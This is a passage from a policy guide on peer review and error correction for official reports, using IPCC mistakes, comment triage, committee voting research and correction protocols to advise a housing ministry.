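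PBL found another major error in the chapters. A study had projected a 50 to 60 per cent fall in extreme wind and turbulence over African fishing grounds, but the chapter authors reported it as a 50 to 60 per cent fall in the fisheries' productivity. Checking claims against their sources should catch this kind of misreading.

PBL itself was responsible for another of the chapter errors, in text it supplied in 2005. The report said that 55 per cent of the Netherlands lies below sea level, but that figure is the share prone to flooding, made up of 26 per cent below sea level and 29 per cent at risk from rivers. The IPCC trusted a Dutch agency on Dutch geography, reviewers commented on the chapter without noticing the error, and a Dutch journalist found it only after the glacier story broke. The housing ministry's own statistics office could make a similar mistake, so figures from an official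 supplier need the same check as any others.

### Who may overrule the authors

An organiser has to decide what happens when a reviewer and the authors disagree. At the IPCC, the authors make the final decision, while the National Academies' monitors can block a report's release. Letting authors decide protects them from a reviewer who is wrong or who wants a different policy, but it also lets a busy author leave a contradiction in place, as the glacier case shows.

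A ministry should probably let the review editor hold back the report but not rewrite it. If she rewrites a passage, she becomes one of its authors, and nobody independent has checked it. She should be able to hold back the report over anything that evidence can settle, such as a number, a quotation or a contradiction. The authors should decide questions of judgment, such as how much weight to give the pilot, and the report should mention the disagreement.

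A hold on publication is hard to maintain when the minister has already scheduled the press conference. A senior official will sometimes want to publish anyway, and may have good reasons. Any official who overrides the hold should have to sign a short explanation, and the ministry should publish it with the report.

The organiser must also decide whether to publish the comments and replies. Some reviewers will be less frank if she does, though she can leave out their names. The strongest argument for publishing is that the Council could diagnose the glacier error only because the IPCC had kept a detailed record. But a record mainly helps after publication. Each reply should also quote the old and new wording, and the review editor should check the new wording against the final draft before publication, in case a reply says "revised" but the change was never made.

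### Ranking comments

Comments differ in importance, and authors who treat them all alike will run out of time. The organiser can ask the review editor to sort them by what would follow if the comment were right:

| Type of comment | If the comment is right | What the authors must reply | Who closes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Critical** | The recommendation or a headline figure could change | The evidence, with the old and new wording | The review editor, after an independent check |
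| **Factual** | A sentence is false, unsupported or contradicts another | The old and new wording, or the passage that supports the claim | The review editor |
| **Judgment** | A reasonable expert might have written something different | A short reason | The authors |
| **Editorial** | The meaning stays the same | Nothing | The copy-editor |

A comment's length and tone are poor guides to its importance. Saltz's comment looked like a quibble about style, and a hurried editor could have filed it as editorial, so the authors would never have had to answer it. A second person should therefore check the comments filed as editorial before anyone discards them.

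Sorting comments also takes time. Drafts of the IPCC's 2007 assessment received about 90,000 comments, and drafts of the sixth assessment received more than twice as many. A ministry that invites public comments could now get thousands within a day, because a campaign group can use AI to write them.

If the housing draft receives 3,000 comments, most of them machine-written, answering each one would take 500 hours at ten minutes apiece. If the organiser attaches every comment to a row of the evidence file, the authors can answer each distinct point once. The number of people who make a factual point doesn't matter, since 400 complaints about the household count are no better evidence than one. But software that groups similar comments may hide the one that mentions the blank income fields among 399 that only call the figure too low. The organiser should have the software list every new source,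 number or explanation in a group separately.

The organiser can require each factual comment to give the page, the claim and the evidence against it. Some respondents to the InterAcademy Council's questionnaire suggested a similar rule to stop organised groups from overwhelming the IPCC. The organiser should also check that any source a comment cites exists before the authors rely on it. She should use these checks rather than try to exclude machine-written comments, because detectors make errors and a comment from an AI system can be right. Tenants who want to describe their own experience need a separate form without these requirements, because the rule would otherwise exclude the people the subsidy is for.

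If software sets aside 2,700 of the comments as repetitive or trivial, an assistant can read a random 300 of them. Even if none of those is serious, as many as 25 serious comments could remain among the rest. Reading all 2,700 at two minutes each would take 90 hours, which is feasible for a ministry. Reading 100,000 would not be, so the organiser would have to accept some risk of missing serious comments.

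### Committees that discuss and vote

A ministry may prefer to put disputed points to an advisory committee, but groups are bad at combining what their members know.

In the best-known experiment, reported in *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making* (1985), the psychologists Garold Stasser and William Titus asked groups of four students to choose among three candidates for student president. The full information showed that one candidate was clearly the best. When every member had all of it, 83 per cent of the groups chose that candidate. In other groups, Stasser and Titus divided the candidate's good points among the members, so that each saw only a few. Those groups still had all the information between them, but they mostly talked about what every member already knew, and fewer than a quarter chose the best candidate.

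Later experiments found the same thing. Lu, Yuan and McLeod (2012), in *Twenty-Five Years of Hidden Profiles in Group Decision Making*, combined 65 studies and found that groups with divided information were eight times less likely to find the best answer than groups in which everyone had all the information. The tasks were artificial, often done by students who had never met, and a real committee has more time and more at stake. Still, the housing panel could easily fail in this way. If only one member has read the evaluation in which landlords raised rents, she may mention it once, and the others may go back to discussing the pilot, which they have all read.

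The chair can reduce the risk by collecting a written list from each member before the meeting and starting with the items that appear on only one list. Telling everyone which member has which expertise also helps. In a 1995 experiment by Stasser, Stewart and Wittenbaum, groups that knew this discussed more of the information that only one member had.

The order of voting can matter as well. FDA committee members used to vote one after another, so later voters knew how earlier ones had voted. In 2008 guidance, the FDA told committees to vote simultaneously to keep early votes from swaying later ones. Economists Melissa Newham and Rune Midjord modelled votes from the old system and found signs that some members had followed those before them. Simultaneous voting prevents this, but a confident speaker can still sway members during the discussion beforehand. A chair who worries about that can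 take secret votes before and after the discussion.

It is hard to tell how often committees are right. Zhang, Schwartz and Ross (2019) compared FDA committees' recommendations from 2008 to 2015 with the agency's decisions and found that they differed in 22 per cent of cases. But agreement with the agency doesn't show that a committee was right, and if the FDA rejects a drug, nobody learns how it would have worked in ordinary use.

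Research funding provides a better test, although its panels score proposals instead of voting on a policy. Li and Agha (2015), in *Big Names or Big Ideas*, followed more than 130,000 grants from the US National Institutes of Health. Among funded projects, a score one standard deviation worse was associated with 7 per cent fewer publications and 15 per cent fewer citations. The scores therefore had some predictive value, but not a great deal. The study could not include rejected proposals, which limits what it can show about the panels' worst mistakes.

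A vote is also a poor way to find factual errors. If eleven members each have a 60 per cent chance of being right and judge independently, the majority will be right 75 per cent of the time. But if all eleven rely on the same count of 40,000 households, they will all repeat any error in it, and a vote of 11 to 0 will only make the estimate look more reliable. The committee should vote on what follows from the evidence, after someone else has checked the figures. The report should then give the split and the minority's reasons, because a 6 to 5 decision warrants more caution than an 11 to 0 one.

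### Signing off

Before publication, each section should have one named person responsible for it. That person signs the final text after all work with tools is finished, and confirms that the authors have dealt with every critical and factual comment and that no new claims have been added since the last check. A signature from the whole team is less reliable, because everyone can assume that someone else compared the versions. People change jobs, so the ministry should also name the post that takes over responsibility for corrections.

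### Correcting errors after publication

In 2010 the IPCC had no agreed way to correct its reports. Its leadership discussed a procedure in May of that year (IPCC, 2010), four months after the glacier story broke, and governments adopted one a year later.

Under the protocol that the IPCC (2011) adopted, the current leaders of the relevant volume make the first decision, even if other people led it when the error was made. If they think there may be an error, they consult the chapter's authors. When the authors agree that there is one, they normally write the correction themselves, and the leadership approves it. If they disagree, a small group reviews the text. If the dispute continues, it goes to an independent committee of at least three experts who did not work on the report. If the committee cannot settle it, the IPCC publishes a "Contested Erratum", which describes the alleged error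 and says that the matter remains unresolved.

The last option is a good idea because readers can learn about a serious dispute before everyone agrees. But the procedure can take eight months, plus several steps that have no deadline. The leaders have two months to appoint the review group, which has two months to respond. Appointing the independent committee and getting its answer can take another four months. Simple cases go faster. In November 2013 the IPCC corrected six errors that the report's own authors had found in a summary from that September (*UN panel issues corrections for climate report*, 2013).

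The protocol is also narrow. According to an IPCC (2024) fact sheet, it covers only errors of fact or accuracy that the authors could have avoided at the time. A reader generally can't use it to point out a study the authors missed. That makes sense for a body that will assess the whole literature again in a few years, but the housing ministry may never write another report on rent subsidies. The ministry should accept reports of missing evidence too, and label the resulting change an update if the study came out after the report.

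The IPCC publishes its corrections but tracks claims on a protected website, so the public can't see which ones are pending or why it rejected others. A ministry could keep a public log of every claim instead. This needn't be much work. When PBL invited experts in the Netherlands to report errors in the regional chapters, about 40 reports arrived in a month. Most concerned a different volume, and only two were useful. The log should have deadlines that depend on the possible harm:

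| Suspected error | First public notice | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| One that could change the recommendation | 2 working days | 10 working days |
| Any other false claim, number or reference | 5 working days | 30 working days |
| A spelling or layout mistake | None | With the next correction |

The notice should appear on the report's own web page, because few readers will look for a separate log. Someone who did not write the section should make the decision, after hearing from the person who signed it.

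Each correction should give the date and show the old and new text. The ministry might write: "14 May. Page 9. We have changed the number of eligible households from 40,000 to 52,000 and the annual cost from €72 million to €93.6 million. We are reconsidering the recommendation." An entry like ENISA's "References edited" is not enough. The old version should stay online with a warning on its first page, so that people who relied on it can see what they read.

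The same error may need correcting in several places. PBL found the faulty figure for water stress in Africa in the top summary and on three pages of the impacts report. The evidence file makes repeated uses of a figure easier to find inside the housing report, but it doesn't list the press release, the minister's speech or another ministry's budget forecast. Whoever signs the correction should therefore write to the people who used the old figure.
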